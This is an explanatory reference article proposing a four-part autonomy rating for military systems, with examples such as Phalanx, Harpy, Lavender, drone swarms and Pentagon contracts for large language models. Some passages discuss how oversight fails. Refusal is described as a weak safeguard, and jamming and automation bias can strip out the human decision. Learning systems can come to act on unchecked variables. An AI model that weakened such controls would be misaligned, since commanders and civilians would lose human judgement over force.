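# Rating the autonomy of military systems by function, time, environment and learning

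## Machine autonomy and the four things the rating measures

Machine autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a task without human input during the task. Armed forces have used it for generations, first in torpedoes that steer themselves towards a ship, then in guns that automatically fire on incoming missiles, and more recently in uncrewed undersea vehicles that navigate on their own. Engineers, officers and diplomats often sort such systems into "levels" of autonomy, from remote control up to full independence. A single scale like this can place very different machines at the same level.

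A finer method rates each system on four dimensions: how strictly the machine's functions are kept separate, how long it runs before people revise its software, how hard it is to settle in advance which features of a situation matter, and whether the machine can start to rely on features that no human has checked. The four ratings, kept separate, form the system's autonomy profile. A higher rating on each means less human constraint.

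### Machine autonomy and moral autonomy

The word "autonomous" covers ordinary machines as well as alarming ones. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) uses it for any machine that performs some task on its own once activated. In that sense, anti-lock brakes have a little autonomy, as does the system that takes over a military aircraft when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground.

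Philosophers usually mean something much stronger by autonomy. For them, an autonomous being makes its own choices and can answer for them, which is why courts treat a competent adult differently from a small child. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) distinguish "making choices" from "executing processes" and hold that machines have so far only done the latter. Responsibility requires autonomy, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, but a system can have a good deal of technical autonomy without anyone having reason to hold it responsible. Machine autonomy therefore implies neither free will nor moral agency, and a high degree of it does not bring a machine closer to deserving blame or settle who should answer for its actions.

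Confusing the two senses has had practical effects. British military doctrine once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis the Ministry of Defence could state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions and criticised this one for setting a threshold so high that a ban based on it would not cover the weapons that states already have or will soon have. The criticism is sound, because a missile can destroy the wrong ship without understanding its commander's intent. Britain has since softened its wording.

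### Autonomous weapon systems and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. This wording follows the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, whose definition is the most commonly cited according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross defines nearly the same class of weapons by their autonomy in two critical functions, selecting targets and applying force to them. In its 2016 text, selection includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets. A missile carrier that drives itself to the launch site but leaves selection and attack to its crew is not an autonomous weapon system.

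The word "select" distinguishes an autonomous weapon from a homing missile. A person launches a homing missile at a specific target, and the missile then steers itself, often with no further contact with the people who fired it. An autonomous weapon differs in the task it performs, according to CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk from the American think tank where Scharre then worked. People put the weapon into operation and write its instructions, but the machine chooses which particular object to hit.

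Diplomats have since had to decide how much difference it makes if a human describes the target. A group of government experts has spent years on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The group's draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), stated that a system still fits its characterisation of autonomous weapons even if a human operator sets the parameters of the system's targets. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished between attackers who have themselves identified a particular enemy formation and attackers who give the system a category of targets and let it determine which objects in that category to attack. A system that works from a category still fits the characterisation.

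The 2026 wording covers only lethal weapons and depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari called it a mixed success that leaves key questions open. Those questions will probably come back, because on 21 November 2026 states agreed to open a path towards an international agreement (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

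Specialists describe a human's role in an operation by its relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine performs an action, then waits for a person to approve the next one. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without waiting, but a person watches it and can halt it. A human out of the loop cannot intervene. These terms make sense only for a stated task, since the same machine may navigate with nobody in the loop but wait for permission to fire.

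Governments also disagree on which weapons count as autonomous. The American definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, while the Dutch definition of 2017 covers only attacks that nobody can stop after launch. A ship's defence gun with an officer standing by to switch it off is therefore an autonomous weapon system under the American definition but not the Dutch one.

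### Why one scale fails

A landmine is far less sophisticated than a remotely piloted aircraft but operates with far less supervision. The mine is a pressure switch and a charge. Once a soldier has armed it, no one watches it, and it will explode when anything presses the switch. An aircraft such as the US Army's Gray Eagle has much more software and can take off, land and fly between points by itself, but a crew follows the mission and makes the important decisions. A scale that combined sophistication with freedom from supervision might put both systems somewhere in the middle, and a commander could not learn from the rating what either could do wrong.

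The mine also shows that the technique a weapon uses is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Conn et al. (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, ask regulators to distinguish the function a machine automates from the method it uses. Scharre compares the mine with a toaster. Both are simple mechanical devices that run with the human out of the loop, but the mine kills people.

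Scharre's essay is the best-known break with the single scale. Published "levels" rarely agreed with one another, the essay noted, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recently thrown the idea out. Scharre put three independent dimensions in its place:

- the task that the machine performs;
- the command relationship between human and machine, which the loop terms describe;
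- the sophistication of the machine, for which people use words like "automatic", "automated", "autonomous" and "intelligent" without any clear boundary between them.

The CNAS presentation ranked the task as the most important. A self-driving car may choose its lane and route, but a person still chooses the destination, so calling the car "autonomous" is incomplete without saying which tasks it performs on its own. For the same reason, Scharre considered "full autonomy" meaningless.

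These dimensions work well for the mine and the aircraft but less well for two copies of the same weapon. Suppose one army launches a radar-hunting missile over an empty desert the day after technicians revised its list of enemy radars, and another launches an identical missile over a busy port with a list that is two years old. The task, command relationship and sophistication are the same, yet the second launch is plainly more worrying. Sophistication also combines properties that a rater would want to separate, because an elaborate program that never changes may be easier to trust than a short one that alters itself in use.

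Lundgren and Wood find a related difficulty with the standard definition of autonomous weapons, which is so broad that it includes landmines, missile interceptors and other weapons that have existed for decades. They keep something close to it as a base and add details as needed, so that a refined definition refers to a weapon "with autonomy of level *n*" in named functions. They let whoever writes the definition decide what *n* measures. The four-part rating can fill that gap by replacing *n* with a profile.

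### Four example systems

Phalanx is a close-in defence gun for ships, with a radar and a rapid-fire cannon on one mount. The US Navy and other navies carry it as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires without an order for each engagement, but the crew can stop it. By 2015, according to CNAS, at least thirty countries had supervised defences of this general type, because rockets and missiles can arrive too fast and in too large a number for human operators to handle.

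Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, in effect a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives into the radar. Its operators choose the area and the kinds of radar before launch, and the weapon finds the particular radar. Loitering weapons that can attack on their own are common enough that *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists them in their own table.

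A long-endurance undersea vehicle is an uncrewed submarine that surveys or patrols for weeks or months. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so its owners seldom hear from it and can send it little information. Many carry only sensors, but CNAS named submarine hunters among the most likely early autonomous weapons.

The learning drone is a hypothetical system that flies reconnaissance over contested ground, can strike the vehicles it finds, and changes its own software in flight based on what it observes.

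### Variables, models, training and updates

The ratings for time, environment and learning rest on a few technical ideas, which a toy version of a ship's gun can illustrate. (The real Phalanx is more complicated.) The toy controller gives every approaching object a score:

score = (*a* × speed) + (*b* × how directly the object is heading for the ship)

If the score passes a set threshold, the gun fires. Speed and heading are tactically relevant variables because they can differ from one case to the next and their values should change what the gun does. The object's colour is also a variable, but it is not tactically relevant here.

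The whole formula is a model, a rule that turns measurements into an output. The numbers *a* and *b* are its parameters, which set how much weight each variable carries. An engineer could choose them by hand, or a computer could find them through training. In training, the computer works through thousands of recorded objects, each labelled as a missile or not, and adjusts *a* and *b* a little after each mistake until the scores separate missiles from everything else. Modern models work the same way but have millions or billions of parameters, and their inputs are often raw images, so nobody can simply read off which features of a scene the output depends on. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes such systems, in contrast to older weapons, as "trained, not programmed", and warns that they do not behave predictably in conditions unlike those of their training.

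In a software update, people change the code or swap in parameters from a new round of training, ideally after testing the result. Between updates, a frozen model's parameters stay the same no matter how much it encounters. In-mission learning occurs when the system changes its own parameters, memory or rules based on its experience during an operation. The change can be modest, as when the toy gun shifts *a* from 0.6 to 0.7. It can also add a new term to the formula, such as *c* × some pattern in the radar echo that no engineer considered, so that whether the gun fires depends partly on that pattern.

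### The four dimensions

No published text appears to state the four dimensions together. They come from separate literatures on the definition of weapons, human control, the design of uncrewed vehicles and machine learning. Official definitions also differ in which dimensions they include. The Red Cross's definition is based on functions. Norway in 2017 set apart existing weapons that work within tight limits of space and time, while France in 2016 and China in 2018 included learning in their descriptions. Other scales combine some of the dimensions. For example, NIST, the US standards institute, treats mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans as separate axes.

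The rating for function depends on how firmly each task that the machine performs alone is separated from its other tasks, especially the critical functions. A function is compartmentalised if its inputs, outputs and permissions are kept separate from those of other functions. An undersea vehicle rates low if it steers around obstacles by itself but its navigation software cannot send commands to a weapon. The learning drone rates high if its search program passes a vehicle to its tracking program, which passes it on to weapon release, with no person or fixed limit in between. Lundgren and Wood break an attack into the steps that the US military calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and observe that a machine which tracks a target identified by a human raises far fewer worries than one which finds the target itself. A count of autonomous functions would miss these differences,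 because people may have firmer control over a machine with ten well-separated functions than over one with three that feed one another.

Time in this rating means the update interval, which is how long the system runs between one human revision of its software or model and the next. A ship's gun whose software technicians can correct between patrols rates low, while a vehicle that spends half a year under the ice with the software it had on departure rates high. The published work mostly concerns a related quantity, how long a machine operates without outside help. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats long operation under uncertainty as a mark of autonomous systems, and Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) lists longer operation among the ways in which newer weapons go beyond older defensive ones. SIPRI (2020) comes closer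 to the update interval, raising the concern that autonomy puts more distance, in time among other things, between a human decision to use force and its consequences. The update interval measures one part of that distance, the age of the last human judgement that went into the software. It also differs from the length of a mission, since a Harpy may fly for only a few hours but use a radar list that no one has revised for years.

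The environment rating depends on whether people could write down, before the operation, which variables matter and what the system should do about each. Over open water, with missiles coming in, the list is short and consists largely of speed and heading, so Phalanx rates low on environment. Such a list soon proves inadequate in a town, where a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman, a farmer guarding his shop or a fighter about to surrender, and the signs that tell them apart vary from street to street. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (2017), on uncrewed combat aircraft, concedes that designers may be unable to conceive of every situation such a machine will meet, and the French paper of 2016 called it unrealistic to program them all in advance. The rating does not measure physical hardship. The deep ocean is hard on machines, but it contains few civilians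 and few kinds of object, which is partly why CNAS expected autonomous weapons to appear in such places first.

The learning rating depends on whether the system can, while in use, start to act on a variable that no human has checked. A frozen model rates low, regardless of its size or how it got its parameters. A system that only adjusts the weight of variables its designers chose rates higher, and one that adds new variables and acts on them immediately rates highest. The learning drone might come to treat a tarpaulin over a truck bed as a sign of an enemy vehicle because the first few hostile trucks it met had one. The capacity is also useful when the surroundings are unknown or changing, because robots that keep learning throughout their working lives acquire skills their designers did not anticipate (*Acceptable Misalignment*, 2026). In military use, the review *Applications of human-machine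 collaborative decision-making* identifies a conflict between variables that humans define and variables that machines discover.

Some writers would include learning in the definition of "autonomous". Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrites itself in the field almost certainly could not pass the tests the law requires, so this definition would largely decide in advance whether autonomous weapons are lawful. Their criticism is aimed at Taddeo and Blanchard and is a little harsh, since under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition a weapon only "may also" be able to change its own rules. Rating learning separately avoids the dispute, because Phalanx and Harpy can then count as autonomous weapon systems with a low rating for learning, and the learning drone as one with a high rating.

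## Compartmentalised functions: what the system may do and what it is walled off from

The rating for function depends on which functions the machine performs without a person and whether one of them can change what another does. Suppose a patrol boat's autopilot miscalculates the boat's position. An autopilot that can only steer will take the boat to the wrong place, but one that also sets which waters the boat's gun treats as hostile can cause the gun to sink a ferry.

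The number of automated functions is a separate matter. A landmine performs only two, sensing pressure and exploding, but nothing stands between them.

### What machines already do alone

SIPRI's 2017 survey covered 381 military systems, 175 of them armed, and sorted their autonomous functions into five areas. One system can appear in several areas.

| Area | Systems | What the machine may do |
|---|---|---|
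| Mobility | 277 | take off, land, follow a route, home in on a signal |
| Targeting | 154 | recognise, track and rank targets, sometimes attack them |
| Intelligence | 56 | detect intruders or gunfire, draw maps, assess threats |
| Interoperability | 55 | share data with other machines, move in formation |
| Self-maintenance ("health management") | 42 | recharge, detect faults such as engine failure |

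SIPRI did not try to list every system, so its counts show which functions are common but not how many such systems exist. Of the 154 targeting systems, 50 only advise a human operator. Another 49 can attack without direct human involvement, and most of these protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. For 31 more, SIPRI could not establish whether they only advise. The remaining 24 feed target information to people or to other weapons, and all but one are definitely unarmed.

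Those 24 show why the second question is necessary. The Triton, a large American surveillance drone, has no weapons, but it can recognise targets, mark them for someone else's strike and help to check the damage afterwards. SIPRI also describes a sensor on the PackBot, a small ground robot, that locates snipers from the sound of their shots, with a reported accuracy of 94 per cent. It gives nearby soldiers the direction and range and leaves the response to them. If an engineer connected the same sensor to a gun that fired along the reported bearing, the system would gain one function, and it would also fire on the six in every hundred readings that were wrong.

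Some designers have kept functions apart because they did not trust the technology. In 2017, several fighter aircraft accepted spoken commands only for non-critical functions because speech recognition still made too many mistakes.

### Roff's dataset and the decade since

A year before SIPRI's survey, Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, made a similar count. Diplomats in Geneva kept citing the same two or three weapons, Harpy among them, and the Red Cross wanted to know what else states had. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes her dataset of 284 deployed systems from the main manufacturers in five large arms-exporting countries (Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany). Roff coded each system on about 20 variables, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing, recording only whether it had each capability.

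Three indices then grouped these variables. Self-mobility covered a system's ability to move by itself, self-direction covered its ability to identify targets, and self-determination covered its ability to set goals, plan and communicate. Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination. Roff saw the trend more in communications and target identification than in hardware, and expected armed forces to give their systems "more things and vaguer tasks".

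The dataset shows which functions existed in 2016, but its coding cannot show whether one function controls another. A missile that steers itself and identifies targets gets the same two marks whether or not identifying a target can change its course. The sample also covers only five exporters, which leaves out Israeli manufacturers and therefore Harpy.

Roff's expectation about vaguer tasks has held up well. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes work on "full mission autonomy", in which people set a broad goal and the machine plans how to reach it. Boeing's Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma are examples, although most aircraft of this kind are meant to fly as wingmen under a human pilot's direction. The German firm Helsing has let its software fly a Gripen fighter in mock combat against a piloted Gripen, with a human supervisor on board. Ukrainian firms sell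 cheaper modules that complete a drone's attack after jamming has cut its radio link.

Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can complete an attack alone once a human has selected the target. According to a New York Times report that Transformer quotes, weapons that stay out for long periods and pursue many categories of target by themselves had not yet appeared in early 2026.

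### From finding a target to assessing the strike

For a weapon, the functions that matter most are the six steps of an attack, a sequence that soldiers call the kill chain:

1. find: detect something that may be a target;
2. fix: establish where it is and, as far as possible, what it is;
3. track: keep following it;
4. target: decide whether to attack it and with what;
5. engage: carry out the attack;
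6. assess: judge whether the attack worked.

A machine can also take over only part of a step. Lundgren and Wood divide finding into collecting data, evaluating it, and flagging particular people or objects as hostile. A camera drone that collects images for an analyst has a much smaller part in the attack than software that flags a man on a motorcycle as hostile. The last step, assessing the result of the attack, can matter as much as the first, because an assessment that the target survived can set off another attack if it goes straight back to the weapon rather than to a person as a report.

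Lundgren and Wood's schematic definition has blanks for the functions and the level *n*, where a user can record much of this. The user can also specify whether the weapon learns in use. For the Bumblebee, one might enter tracking and engaging but leave out finding. The template has a single *n* for the whole list, but Lundgren and Wood stress that a system's autonomy can differ from task to task, so a careful user would write a level beside each function.

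The template has no blank for the connections between functions. Two drones that both navigate and attack by themselves would therefore have identical entries, even if one could fire only inside an area that its operators drew before launch, while the other's navigation software could redraw its firing area in flight.

### What makes a compartment real

Keeping functions separate requires, at the most basic level, permissions that restrict which commands each component accepts, since separate boxes on an engineer's diagram do not guarantee separation. Even a badly corrupted steering program cannot fire a torpedo if the launcher accepts no command from it. It also matters who can change a permission. Lundgren and Wood mention missile-armed drones on a reconnaissance flight whose human supervisors switch them to "reconnaissance and strike" when the drones find enemy positions. The search software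 is walled off from the missiles only while the supervisors alone can make that switch.

Functions usually have to exchange something, so the interface between them should accept only a few kinds of message, in a fixed format, and reject everything else. *Systems Engineering of Autonomy* (2020), by a team at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, diagrams teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles with two kinds of line. Solid lines show a shared command relationship, while dashed lines connect members that may share information but cannot influence one another's orders. The notation is useful but understates what information can do. A weapon that attacks whatever is at a reported position will act on a false report, even though the report is not an order. Limiting the kinds and format of messages is therefore not enough if the content of a message can by itself pick a target.

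The Lockheed Martin article also describes integrated systems as a way of "collapsing the kill chain" from detection to engagement. Each handover adds delay and customers want speed, so designers will have to justify any walls they put between functions.

Less obviously, the functions should not share a learned model. Suppose a neural network finds vehicles in camera images, and a copy of it must confirm that a vehicle is military before the weapon fires. If some feature of a school bus causes the first network to classify it as a tank, the copy will make the same error, so the confirmation adds nothing even if the permissions and the interface are faultless.

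A human decision separates two steps only if the person is free to refuse, has time to think and has information about the target from a source other than the machine. Someone who sees a red box on a screen and a button marked "approve" may meet none of these conditions.

### A scale from 0 to 4

Published scales mostly grade how independent or capable a machine is. The following scale, which grades separation, is this reference's own proposal.

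| Rating | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automated function can affect the choice of a target or an attack on it. | An undersea vehicle that navigates alone, with no link from navigation to weapons |
| 1 | The machine reports what it detects. People decide what is a target, using other evidence as well, and attack by separate means. | The PackBot's sniper detector |
| 2 | The machine may pick out or rank targets, or carry out an attack, but a person decides on each target. | An air-defence system whose operator approves every launch; the Bumblebee |
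| 3 | The machine both selects and attacks, within limits that none of its own functions can change. | Phalanx in automatic mode; Harpy |
| 4 | The machine both selects and attacks, and its own functions can change the limits, or there are none. | The learning drone |

The weakest wall on any route to the use of force determines the rating, because one route is enough for an error to lead to force. Steps that share a learned model count as a single step. Each mode has its own rating, so Phalanx rates 2 when its crew must approve each shot and 3 when it fires by itself. If a fault or an enemy can push the system into a more independent mode, the rater should use that mode's rating. The scale is ordinal, so 4 is worse than 2 but not twice as bad, and ratings cannot be meaningfully averaged.

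A landmine rates 3 because nothing inside it can change the pressure at which it explodes. This rating may look lenient because most of the problems with mines concern how long they lie unattended and who walks over them, which other ratings cover.

### Do compartments limit harm?

An error in one function does harm only through the things that function can affect. Walls reduce the number of those things, so a compartmentalised system does less harm than one without walls, provided the walls hold.

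The premise that errors do harm only through what they can affect seems sound, but the attack function can affect a great deal on its own. A gun isolated from every other system on a ship can still shoot at the wrong aircraft. Compartments restrict how far an error spreads, but they do nothing about an error inside the compartment that holds the weapon.

A wall can also cause harm by keeping out information that would have prevented an attack. SIPRI explains that operators of air-defence systems generally feed them the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft during operations, and that the systems use these to work out where it is safe to fire. A battery sealed off from such data would be more dangerous to airliners. One solution is a one-way wall, which lets many functions stop an attack but very few start one. However, an enemy who learns to imitate the "stop" signal can switch off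 a ship's defences. A ship's captain with only seconds to respond to an attack may reasonably want fewer functions to be able to block firing than the commander of a battery beside an airport would.

The weakest part of the argument is whether a system stays walled off from the functions it is denied, and jamming is the clearest example. A Ukrainian module that takes over when the radio link fails is useful because it works without the operator, so a Russian jammer can remove the human step from the attack. The rating stays at 2 if the module can only finish an attack on a target the operator has already chosen, but it is 3 from the moment of launch if the module can choose a new target, even if the link never fails.

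Requiring a human decision between detection and attack can fail to prevent a mistaken attack, even without jamming. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending towards them and decided to fire. The separation between detection and attack worked as designed, since the system could not fire on its own data alone. A human decision between two steps reduces harm only if the people making it correct more errors than they introduce, which depends on their training, the display in front of them and the time they have.

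### Software that recommends targets but never fires

Some of the most consequential military software has no weapon attached. Lavender, which the Israeli military has used, is essentially a database of people. Wood and colleagues, relying mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describe how it combines data such as phone call patterns, messaging data, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person. It then ranks people by score and flags the highest-ranked for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other structures. Israel maintains that a human must approve every lethal or destructive action, and has compared the software to a glorified spreadsheet.

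Lavender cannot attack anything, so it is not an autonomous weapon system under any of the usual definitions. It should still not be rated 0, because its purpose is to influence who is attacked. If people truly decide on each target, its rating is 2.

The difficulty is the word "truly". People tend to accept a computer's suggestion over their own judgement (automation bias), and the way a choice is presented affects what they choose. Wood and colleagues fear that such software lets people hand over the decision about who might live or die while formally keeping it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, has a related worry. According to *ChinaTalk*'s summary in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he thinks the real risks have less to do with killer drones than with generals who trust their dashboards too much.

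An inspector could check whether reviewers or the software select the targets by finding out how often reviewers reject a recommendation, what evidence they see that did not pass through the software, how long they spend on each case, and what happens to an officer who often refuses. If reviewers approve nearly everything on the software's evidence alone, the software is selecting the targets, and the accurate rating is 3 or higher.

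An ordinary intelligence tool can also lead to a strike, for example by mistranslating an intercepted call. Wood and colleagues accept that such a tool can make the same mistakes as software that generates target lists, and be just as inaccurate. The two differ in how their output is meant to be used. A translation is usually checked against other evidence before anyone acts on it, whereas a name on a target list has already passed through most of the steps leading to a strike.

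### Swarms

A swarm, in which many machines coordinate their actions, should be rated as a whole, because the compartments within each machine reveal little about what the machines can do together. SIPRI described a British-sponsored project in which one drone would identify a target and pass it to a smaller drone. If only the smaller drone were armed, a rater who assessed each one separately would find an unarmed scout and a munition that attacks only targets it receives from outside. Both would seem well contained, but together they could find and attack a target with no person involved.

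How a swarm coordinates determines where its functions can be walled off. If a central planner instructs every drone, a person can approve the planner's targets, though the enemy can jam the links. If the drones decide by voting or bidding, there is no single handover where a person could approve targets. In the Lockheed Martin team's description of swarming, there are no individual plans, and all autonomy except control of each vehicle is at the level of the swarm.

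Functions are hardest to wall off when each drone simply reacts to its neighbours, like a bird in a flock. SIPRI notes that such a swarm can work without direct communication between its members, which makes it immune to jamming of those communications. A narrow interface is also impossible, since there are no messages to restrict. If one drone turns to attack, the others may follow because they detected the turn. The remaining option is to put fixed limits inside every drone, such as a boundary it cannot cross or a weapon that stays locked until a person releases it. A rater would also need to know what an armed drone does after it loses contact with the rest, a question Wood and colleagues single out.

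### One general-purpose model for many functions

A large language model can summarise reports, write code, plan deliveries and compare possible targets, all with the same parameters. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found from contract documents that the prototypes covered by these contracts were intended for uses ranging from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by *Scientific American*, American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, through the contractor Palantir, during the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

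Giving a model separate accounts for separate jobs separates its permissions, but the same model still does every job. If it misreads a dialect phrase as a threat when summarising intercepted calls, it may well repeat the mistake when an officer asks it to check the resulting target. The check will then look like independent confirmation, even though both judgements came from the same model. The scale counts these uses as one step unless a different model or a person with other evidence comes between them.

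Companies also train their models to refuse certain requests, but this is a weak wall because refusal is a tendency of the model, not a restriction on what it can reach, and the customer may want less of it. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the final signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). One company's restrictions also cannot bind the whole system. Fudan University points out that a military which combines several suppliers' models weakens each supplier's ability to enforce its rules.

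A narrower use looks more promising. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* reported that OpenAI's technology would turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for a swarm. According to people familiar with the matter, the technology would not operate the drones, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that some defence officials want to limit generative AI to this translation role.

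Translation is effectively separated from other functions only under certain conditions. The translator sits between the commander and every drone, so if it turns "hold at the ridge" into "attack the ridge", all of them receive the wrong order through the proper channel. The separation would be much stronger if the translator could choose only from a short list of commands that included no order to attack, and if the commander had to confirm each instruction before it went out.

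### The dispute over cloud-only deployment

A dispute over what separates a language model from a weapon became public in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal, which it said ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

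OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bases this assurance largely on where the models run. OpenAI keeps them in the cloud, in data centres that users reach over a network, and does not supply them for "edge devices", the computers on board a drone or other equipment in the field. It argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment". The reasoning is that such a weapon must decide in real time, and an enemy can cut its connection to a data centre, so the model has to be on board. OpenAI also relies on its own safety software, classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses), staff with security clearance, and the terms of the contract.

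Hvylya's *A gradient, not a wall* summarises reporting by The Atlantic that Anthropic had already rejected a similar compromise. Anthropic considered the boundary between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". The Atlantic explained that drones can belong to networks that include data centres, and that armed forces will keep them connected to the most powerful models for as long as they can. Transformer describes a drone in which a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer makes the split-second judgement of whether something is a target, while everything else happens in the cloud.

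OpenAI's argument holds for the last seconds of an attack, when a distant model cannot guide a jammed drone. But finding, fixing and choosing targets often happen earlier, while the connection still works. If a cloud model draws up a list of targets and the list goes automatically to drones that complete the attacks with their own small models, the cloud model has selected the targets and no person has decided on any of them. That arrangement rates 3 or 4 even if none of OpenAI's software runs on the drones. It would rate 2 if a person decided on each target, again regardless of where the model runs.

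Missile defence may not need an edge device. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, suggested that AI could tell warheads from decoys and choose which weapon to use, according to Pirate Wires' *Inside Pentagon Anthropic deal culture clash*. A remote model could in principle do this for ground-based launchers with good communications, if the link were fast enough.

Much therefore depends on the contract and the classifiers. The contract language that OpenAI published in February bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons and requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the clause forbids less than it first seems to. OpenAI points out that the contract holds the Pentagon to present rules even if the government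 later changes them. This guards against looser rules in future, but the present ones are still vague. The classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack, according to a source familiar with the negotiations who spoke to The Verge and is quoted in Transformer.

OpenAI's principles of July 2026 have no such condition. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", and the company also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. The critics and the company would need to agree on whether "direct" covers drawing up a target list.

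One solid advantage of cloud hosting is that OpenAI can monitor how the military uses a model and can change or withdraw the model. The company would lose these abilities with any model it released for others to run. For the drone swarm trial, it planned to provide only an open-source model, which its partners could install on their own machines, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*.

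## Time scale: how long a system runs before its software is corrected

Software that can distinguish tanks from school buses in March may fail to in June if the tanks' camouflage has changed. The time rating depends on the interval between software updates, because a longer interval gives such errors more time to appear and do harm before anyone corrects them.

### Three clocks

Once a system is in operation, three clocks are running:

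- The mission clock measures how long the system has been out on its current task.
- The contact clock measures how long ago a person last exchanged information with it.
- The update clock measures how long ago people last revised its software or model.

The length of a mission, the time out of contact and the time since the last software update are easy to confuse because in some machines they are the same. For example, an undersea vehicle that leaves port with new software and stays submerged for two months has been on its mission, out of contact and without an update for those two months.

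A system can run outdated software even on a short mission. *Intelligent Systems at the Edge* (Dillon, Yamada and Conway, 2025), an article from the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes a hypothetical military command that keeps 10,000 drones switched off in a warehouse for months until a crisis. One of those drones might fly for twenty minutes, in radio contact throughout, with software that predates the crisis.

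A long mission can also run on recently updated software. *Meaningful Human Command* describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed boat that patrols the ocean by itself and switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. If its owners also sent it new software every week, the boat could patrol for three months without using software more than about a week old.

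A system can stay in contact with its operator without having its software updated. Many Ukrainian drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves the enemy no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that these drones had grown from about a fifth to 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses. The operator stays in contact for the whole flight, but this does not update any target-recognition software on board. The operator can overrule an outdated model, but only one error at a time, and only if the error is visible on the screen.

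The time rating measures how long a system has run since its last software update, because terms such as "in the loop" and the function rating already cover what people can do during an operation. Patching a drone's radio does not update its target recognition. Of the components that can affect the use of force, a rater should therefore measure from the last update of the one that has gone longest without one.

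### How a frozen model goes out of date

In an air-defence version of the toy gun controller, engineers train the model on recordings of propeller-driven attack drones, all of them slow, and of ordinary aircraft, most of them faster. Training therefore gives low speed a large weight as a sign of a hostile drone. The engineers test the model on more recordings from the same months, find that it works, and freeze it.

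Then the enemy fits its drones with jet engines. The software gives a jet drone a low score because it flies fast, and the gun does not fire. An engineer who read through the software would find no fault in it. The software used low speed as a proxy for hostility, which the sensors cannot measure, and the enemy's drones are no longer slow.

The controller's output does not show the problem. *Meaningful Human Command* gives the example of a ground robot whose software reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the image fits the model. A commander can reasonably rely on it in familiar conditions, but the software might report the same confidence for cardboard wheels that an enemy has cut out to deceive it.

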